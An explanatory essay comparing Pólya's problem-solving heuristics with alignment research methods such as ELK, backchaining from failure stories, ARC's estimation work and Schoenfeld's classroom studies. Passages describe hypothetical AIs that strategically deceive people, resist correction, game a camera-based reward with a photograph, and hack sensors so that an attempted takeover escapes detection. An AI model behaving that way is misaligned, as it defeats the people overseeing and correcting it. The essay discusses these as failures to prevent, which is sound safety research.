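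Neither Xu's text nor the passage from Tao mentions Pólya, so any comparison with him is an interpretation. Xu's search for a case that breaks the algorithm is close to Pólya's advice to try extreme cases, such as the very flat triangle. Letting one hack control both cameras is an extreme case too, the limit of hacks that tend to occur together. Generalizing from a special case is harder for Xu than in Pólya's problem of the two ships. The case with one ship at anchor solved the general problem only because motion is relative, and nothing comparable guarantees that an algorithm for small circuits will work on a real AI. Christiano hopes at best for some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a way the algorithm could go wrong, and doesn't expect a proof of safety.

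### Backwards from a good outcome

Some alignment researchers work backwards, as Pólya did with the two pails. Orthogonal, a small research organisation, calls this backchaining. Orthogonal starts from an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives advanced AI and asks what would have to happen first. In its view, things go well if a powerful AI pursues the right goal. That requires a goal written entirely in mathematics, so that its meaning can't shift as the AI's concepts change, and an AI that accepts such a goal and chooses actions that serve it. Orthogonal has a candidate goal, called QACI, and leaves aside questions outside this chain, such as what goals GPT-4 has.

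Pólya's chain ended at 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, which anyone with two pails can carry out, whereas Orthogonal's ends at two unsolved problems, and it isn't obvious that either is easier than the original. The choice of chain also depends on the belief that current AI systems aren't the kind of thing one can align. Somebody who rejects that belief has good reason to study the questions that Orthogonal leaves aside. Even if every step is sound, the work may take too long. Orthogonal expects to finish in time in only a minority of possible futures, perhaps fewer than a tenth.

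This kind of backchaining is still useful for deciding what to work on. It is much weaker as evidence that the plan will work, because people can draw a chain back from almost any good outcome if the chain can start with an unsolved problem.

### Backwards from a failure

Christiano tests a proposed training method by trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He works backward from that outcome, asking what kind of model would behave well in training and still act this way, and whether training would produce that model rather than another. If he can't rule the story out, he changes the method or looks for a new one. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it usually behaves, so he can go through many ideas quickly.

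A story can fail because its details contradict each other. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, including the computer that stores its data, so it never needs the concepts people use. He noticed that this is impossible, because the computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains it. But the same problem arises if the AI's model is merely more fine-grained than ours, or just alien, so he changed the story and kept the objection. A contradiction in one story doesn't answer the objection to a training method if a slightly different story still works.

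Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked what makes a story plausible enough to count. Shah offered one that seems to fit any method. In it, the designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and something terrible happens when that circumstance comes up. Nothing in this story contradicts what we know. If it counts, every method fails and we can't use the search to tell good methods from bad ones.

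Christiano regards this as the beginning of a story. He would then ask why that rule and that circumstance make the AI kill people, and keep adding details until they contradict each other or he is fairly convinced that they fit. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he has to decide when to stop. Shah didn't think they disagreed, but said that the method takes a fair amount of intuition and that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's. That is a weakness in a method that other people are supposed to use. Christiano cites the precedent of modern cryptography, which began with stories about how someone might learn your secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions.

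Adam Shimi describes a narrower version in *The “Backchaining to Local Search” Technique in AI Alignment* and credits Evan Hubinger with teaching it. The chain has to end in local search, which includes training methods like gradient descent that improve a model through many small changes. Suppose we train a system to make Shimi's friend Tom smile, and score it by whether a camera sees him smiling. The worry is that the system will put a photograph of Tom in front of the camera, so Shimi checks whether training could produce this behaviour. The photograph gets a perfect score, and small changes to the behaviour, such as holding it slightly out of view, lower the score. Using a photograph is also much simpler than making a person smile. Shimi concludes that failures of this kind should be common, which agrees with the many known examples.

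The argument explains why training would keep producing the photograph better than it explains how training would first arrive at it, since training can't reinforce the behavior if the system never tries anything like it. Shimi suggests that if we can't complete the chain, we may have missed a scenario, or the failure may require a completely different kind of learning algorithm. The method may also be unsuitable, since we don't need a scenario to know that no model anyone will train contains the whole of reality.

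### Would Darwin have passed?

Xu expects to produce concrete examples or algorithms within days or weeks, not just a feeling of understanding more. He also distrusts unguided exploration and recommends asking what you hope to learn before starting a calculation. A commenter replied that this advice would have kept Charles Darwin from joining the voyage of the *Beagle*, where he spent five years exploring and began to notice how animals changed gradually along a continent.

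The commenter's better example is Darwin's work after the voyage. Darwin was convinced that species change and spent about a year and a half trying to find out why. Within a few months he saw that breeders change animals by choosing which ones reproduce. It took him roughly another year to see that selection could also happen in nature, an idea that came to him in a carriage shortly after he read Malthus. In between he read, wrote and talked to breeders, but the commenter doubts that he had much concrete progress to show.

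Xu had written at the start that he was describing one way to do one type of research, and that there were other productive ways. The commenter acknowledged this but worried that readers would forget it by the end of a long list of tips. Another reader asked whether "days or weeks" was the right scale for other alignment research, or for the theory of computation.

Darwin's case shows that a strict rule about visible progress can exclude important work, but not that holding on to a confusion for a year is usually a good idea, since we rarely hear about the people who did so and found nothing. Darwin could also question breeders and examine specimens, whereas Xu recommends short cycles partly because theorists get so little feedback from the world. Xu's rule makes most sense once a researcher knows what would count as an algorithm or a counterexample, and is a poor guide for someone still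 looking for the right question.

### Where the loop has led

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards solving ELK or towards a clear sense of why it is hard. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that ELK made sense as philosophy but that they had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. ARC has moved from ELK to the question of whether one can estimate a neural network's average output by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC's conjecture that one can is called the matching sampling principle.

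This would be useful because some disasters are too rare to find by testing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

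The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* begins with a version of the principle that doesn't work. This version says that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets an estimator match random sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the estimator must do as well in about the same time. But the "explanation" could just be the answer. ARC fixes this by splitting the input into two parts, c and x, and asking for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. There can be far too many values of c for a short explanation to list all the answers. ARC doesn't present this as an example of Xu's loop, but it looks very much like one, because a trivial case breaks a general statement and clarifies what the researchers wanted.

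The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also made progress through special cases. According to *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton's team at ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but did worse than more sophisticated methods that didn't, and the team moved on to theory about simpler networks with random weights. By the end of 2025, ARC researchers had solved the geometric problem of estimating the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every direction in a given random set. They also had an algorithm for simple random networks that was competitive with sampling in tests, and partial results for a network with one trained layer. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithm for random networks.

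A network with random weights lacks the structure that training produces, which is the part that matters for safety. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center admits that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate, and writes that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

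Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now making a specific bet that can turn out to be wrong. In the comments, he says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

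The camera problem also remains. Christiano imagines using an estimator to predict the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. The estimate should jump when an AI starts trying to take over, unless the takeover is so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. This exception is the case of one hack and two cameras again, and Christiano says that ARC will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of people's observations and not just to the observations.

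## Whether general heuristics help, and with which problems

Turner, Xu and Wentworth recommend their methods mostly from experience. A better test would be to teach such methods to some people and not to others, then give everyone the same problems. That would be hard to do with alignment researchers, but education researchers have done it with mathematics students.

### Seven students and five strategies

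Alan Schoenfeld took up education research partly because he had read *How to Solve It*. *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) reports an experiment with seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley. The students took a test of five problems, with 20 minutes for each. Over the next two weeks, they all worked on the same 20 problems and saw the same solutions, and then they took another five-problem test. Schoenfeld also gave four of them, chosen at random, a list of five strategies: draw a diagram, look for an induction if the problem contains a whole number n, argue by contradiction, try a similar problem with fewer variables, and set subgoals. Notes beside these students' solutions showed where each strategy was used.

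| Student | Taught heuristics | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 6 | Yes | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 7 | Yes | 0 | 2 | +2 |

Every trained student improved more than any untrained one, which would happen by chance once in 35 times. But two of the trained students went from solving no problems on the first test to solving two on the last, no more than two of the untrained students solved. People who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time even without training.

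The students thought aloud as they worked, and the recordings are more informative than the scores. One problem was to prove that, for positive p, q, r and s,

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1)/(pqrs) ≥ 16

The left side is a product of four factors of the form (x² + 1)/x, so it is enough to show that each is at least 2. This holds because (x − 1)² is never negative, so x² + 1 ≥ 2x. Three of the four trained students solved the problem by reducing the number of variables. Two of the untrained students got stuck in the algebra with all four variables. The third had noticed from the practice problems that she should try one variable, but she ran out of time before proving that case.

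Another problem was to find how many subsets a set of n elements has. Counting them for n = 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, 4 and 8, and each new element doubles the number because we can add it to any earlier subset or leave it out. All four trained students solved this. None of the untrained students tried small values of n, though they had seen four similar problems and could later quote some of the practice problems nearly word for word.

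Schoenfeld made things easy for the trained students by using problems that each suited one of the five strategies, keeping the list in front of them throughout, and having the experimenter tell them every five minutes to stop and look at it. Even so, training in contradiction and subgoals made no clear difference. So some students can use a heuristic if somebody has chosen a list that fits the problems and keeps reminding them of it. German researchers later ran a similar experiment with 28 student teachers, and the group that had both practice and heuristics did significantly better. *The Use of Problem Solving Strategies in Teaching Mathematics* (Schumacker and Beasley, 2000) also reports higher test scores, in two separate studies, for students who had learned strategies. However, it describes the design both as randomly assigned and as "causal-comparative", a term that usually means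 comparing groups that already exist, so it is unclear how much weight the result deserves.

### Which strategy, and when?

Earlier attempts to teach Pólya's methods had gone worse. Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* describes studies from 1967 and 1973 in which students learned supposedly general heuristics but couldn't transfer them to new areas. It also quotes Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who summed up his field's attitude as "Polya revered and Polya ignored". AI researchers knew Pólya's work, but it was too informal to build on.

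Schoenfeld's explanation is that Pólya described his strategies well enough for people to recognise them but not well enough for beginners to use them. "Try special cases" is really a family of strategies, and the right cases depend on the problem. For a sum of n terms, it helps to try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But if we want to know what happens to a polynomial's roots when we reverse the order of its coefficients, going through n = 1, 2, 3 may not help, and it is better to choose a polynomial that is easy to factor. For example, the roots of (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2) are −1/2, −4 and 2/3. Reversing the coefficients changes them to −2, −1/4 and 3/2, so each root becomes its reciprocal.

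In a third problem, each term of a sequence is the average of the previous two. The useful special case starts with 0 and 1, continues 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, and approaches 2/3. Other starting values only shift and stretch this sequence, so the limit is always two thirds of the way from the first term to the second.

Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, counts at least a dozen ways to make an easier related problem, and reports that students can master all of them if they learn the main ones separately. But if a teacher announces the strategy and then sets exercises on it, Schoenfeld thinks it becomes an algorithm rather than a heuristic in Pólya's sense, because the students no longer have to decide what to try.

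Deciding what to try is a skill too. One of the trained students in the 1979 experiment knew how to reduce the number of variables but ignored the list until the five-minute reminder. Schoenfeld later recorded more than a hundred attempts by students at unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of them, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. A mathematician given a difficult problem spent more than half his time making sense of it. He had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students, but he solved it because he kept checking his progress and gave up on approaches that weren't working.

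Schoenfeld taught this in his own course by walking around the room and asking students what they were doing, why, and how it would help. At first they couldn't answer. By the end of the semester they were preparing their answers in advance, and fewer than 20% of their attempts followed the old pattern. They also solved more problems, though this may be partly because Schoenfeld was an unusually devoted teacher. Xu's habit of worrying after three days in one mode serves a similar purpose in alignment research. But it is harder to judge when to give up on a problem that takes a year and a half, as Darwin's did, than on one that takes 20 minutes.

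### The case for subject knowledge

Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010), in *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*, accept that students can learn to use Pólya's strategies but deny that this makes students better at solving problems. They say that no body of randomised, controlled experiments has shown such an improvement in more than half a century.

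Sweller and colleagues think skill at solving problems consists mostly of remembering a great many kinds of problem and the moves that solve them. Their main example is chess. In experiments that began with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, players saw a position for five seconds and then tried to reproduce it. Masters got about 70% of it right and weekend players about 30%. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, both groups got about 30%. So the masters' advantage came from having learned tens of thousands of real positions and the best moves in them, not from better memory in general. Sweller and colleagues think beginners in mathematics should build up a similar store by studying worked examples, a method supported by many controlled experiments. They argue that one general method, looking for differences between where you are and where you want to be and trying to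 reduce them, doesn't need to be taught because people already use it automatically.

Hake (2010), in *Latest Doceamus against inquiry-based learning*, quotes Schoenfeld's reply that making people choose between general problem solving and mathematical knowledge sets up "a straw man". Schoenfeld says mathematics has its own problem-solving techniques, and he sees plenty of evidence that students can learn them. He had also pointed out that chess players at the limit of their ability rely on strategy as well as remembered positions, and that mathematicians care most about problems that aren't routine.

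Sweller and colleagues are right that seven students are too little evidence. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. "If you see a whole number n, try 1, 2 and 3" is much like what a chess master learns, because it links a familiar pattern to a move. Schoenfeld and Herrmann asked students to sort mathematics problems by similarity before and after a month-long course in problem solving. At first the students sorted them by the objects the problems described. Afterwards they sorted them more by method of solution, as experts do, so a course in heuristics may work partly by teaching people to recognise kinds of problem.

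Worked examples require somebody to have solved similar problems already. Alignment researchers can and probably should learn probability or cryptography from them, but nobody has a worked example of a reporter that stays honest about things people can't check.

### When specialised methods fail

Wentworth thinks general skills matter most for problems we don't yet basically understand. Engineers can build a bridge with specialised methods that usually work. If such methods were enough for fusion power or cancer, we would already basically understand those problems. Someone who wants an advantage over the specialists therefore has to bring something from outside their field, such as skill at building models and noticing bottlenecks, or a subject like linear algebra that is useful in many fields. Much of this is knowledge, so Wentworth's idea of a general skill is broader than Pólya's and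 has something in common with Sweller and colleagues' argument.

Wentworth's example is Proset, a card game in which each card has dots of various colours. The aim is to find a group of cards where every colour appears an even number of times, such as a red and blue card, a blue and green card, and a red and green card. To write a program for this, we can turn each card into a column with a 1 for every colour it has and a 0 for every colour it lacks. Then we need columns that add up to zero in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and linear algebra has a standard method for finding them. To look up that method, someone first has to notice that the card game is a linear algebra problem. To practise noticing, Wentworth recommends keeping 10 or 20 unsolved problems in mind and trying each new technique on them. His own list included nuclear fusion and genetically engineering a dragon.

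Wentworth's argument gives a reason to look beyond specialised methods, but it doesn't show that general ones will succeed. A commenter pointed out that fusion, cancer and most of Wentworth's other examples are problems where experiments are very expensive or unethical. Better thinking may not help much if what we lack is information.

Adam Shimi objected that Proset is a well-defined problem. The pioneers of computer science had to ask what a computation is, and recognising when a known technique applies is less useful for a question like that. Shimi considers finding good problems a separate skill, and doubts that the techniques for simplifying an exact problem help make a vague one exact. Turner had similarly warned about relaxing problems that aren't well-posed.

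Wentworth disagreed. The P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is stated exactly. Computer scientists have stated many variants, but he thinks these are all as difficult as the original, so finding a real simplification is as fuzzy a task as any in alignment. To turn an intuition into a formal problem, he suggests trying examples, looking for where a proof fails, and borrowing ideas from similar systems. These closely resemble Pólya's heuristics, though Wentworth doesn't mention him here. He adds that the mathematics shouldn't assume more than the intuition does. For example, someone who believes only that a quantity rises between 0 and 1 shouldn't assume that it equals x².

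Wentworth is probably right that stating a problem exactly doesn't make it easy to simplify. But people with an exact statement can tell when they have finished, and Shimi's pioneers had no such statement.

### Looking back without an answer key

ELK fits Pólya's three parts of a problem fairly well. The unknown is a way to train the reporter, the data are the predictor and the cases that people can label, and the condition is that the reporter also answers honestly in cases that people can't label. Nobody has defined "honestly" in general. Christiano and colleagues can reject a method when it leads to a clearly wrong answer, but they would need a general definition to prove that a method works.

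In his early experiments, Schoenfeld chose the problems and fixed the goals himself. In 2013 he listed this as one of the limitations of that work, since both often change as people work outside the laboratory. Xu changes what he wants from an algorithm all the time, so even a large and careful classroom study would leave out a good part of his research.

Looking back carries over to alignment better than one might expect, because Pólya's checks don't require knowing the right answer. A formula for the diagonal of a room must be wrong if it changes when length and height are swapped. Swapping the diamond and the hack in Xu's model of two cameras works in the same way, and Turner could reject a definition of impact that encouraged blackmail before he had a better one. In mathematics, however, these checks supplement a proof, whereas an alignment proposal that passes them may still have flaws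 that nobody thought to check for. Even a proof may start from the wrong assumptions, as Turner came to think his own theorems on power-seeking did.

Shimi compares alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists test their models against the world, and engineers try things out and fix what breaks, but neither approach works directly on an AI that nobody has built. The comparison fits less well now that researchers can observe and measure many failures in existing systems, though it still applies to systems more capable than these. Shimi concludes that alignment should borrow ways of gaining knowledge wherever it can, especially from theoretical computer science.

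One example concerns Goodhart's law, the idea that if you optimise hard for a measure of what you want, it stops being a good measure. Somebody who puts on running shoes only to go running could measure their exercise by counting how often they put the shoes on, but if they tried to maximise that count, they would spend the day putting the shoes on and taking them off. People often use the law to argue that it is hard to specify what an AI should do. A critic may reply that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed goal for the measure to miss. Shimi answers that a fixed target should be easier to hit than a moving one, so if the fixed target is too hard, the moving one is too. This uses the reasoning behind relaxation to show that something is difficult. The critic can also see from it which premise to dispute, namely that a moving target is harder to hit, a question Shimi leaves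 open.

### An endless problem and some smaller ones

Alignment may not have a single condition to state. Kaarel Hänni's *alignment is infinite* defines the "big alignment problem" as making things go well as we, or whatever comes after us, keep getting better at thinking, forever. Hänni believes this problem has no final solution because new ways of thinking keep arriving, and it is hard to understand one properly before people have begun to use it. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have worked out how to manage the internet. Someone before Euclid could not have explained what proofs from axioms can do, and mathematicians were still finding out two thousand years later. Hänni thinks a finite method for dealing with whatever comes up is no more likely than a finite method for doing all of mathematics.

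Hänni considers some smaller problems "quite solvable". One is to create a system smarter than humanity that is fine to create, and Hänni's example is humanity next year. This meets the condition but gives AI developers nothing they were looking for, and Hänni admits to answering some related questions by exploiting their wording. Another problem is to end the present period of high risk from AI, which Hänni would do by convincing people to ban artificial general intelligence. That is a political task, and many people would dispute that it is easy. The distinction is still useful, because a researcher can state a smaller problem exactly enough to know when it is solved.

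Even if Hänni is right that the big problem is endless, heuristics could still help. Mathematics is endless in the same sense, and people still develop methods that work on many mathematical problems. Hänni's view is a stronger objection to any plan to solve alignment once and then stop.

### What AI systems find easy

Recent work by AI systems is indirect evidence of how much an exact statement helps. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researcher Sophie Huiberts counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization ("The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", November 2026). Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the disproof, so nobody had to judge whether it looked convincing.

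AI agents can also make progress on alignment problems whose solutions can be scored. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

AI systems seem to be worse at judging which research is worth doing. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had them choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance, since guessing would give 50%, with a typical error of about 5 points on that many pairs. The estimate for humans was 77%. If that is right, people disagree with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, and there is no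 checker like Lean to settle those disagreements.

None of these results tests Pólya's heuristics, because nobody compared systems that used them with systems that didn't. The gap may also come from training, since it is easier to train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

One blogger tried putting heuristics into the prompts of three small language models. On geometry problems, advice to introduce auxiliary elements lowered one model's score by 25% and raised another's by 14%. The write-up doesn't give the number of problems, so these differences could be noise. Some of the heuristics, such as the pigeonhole principle, are also standard proof techniques rather than Pólya's questions. A larger version would be easy to run, but scoring it would again require problems with known answers.
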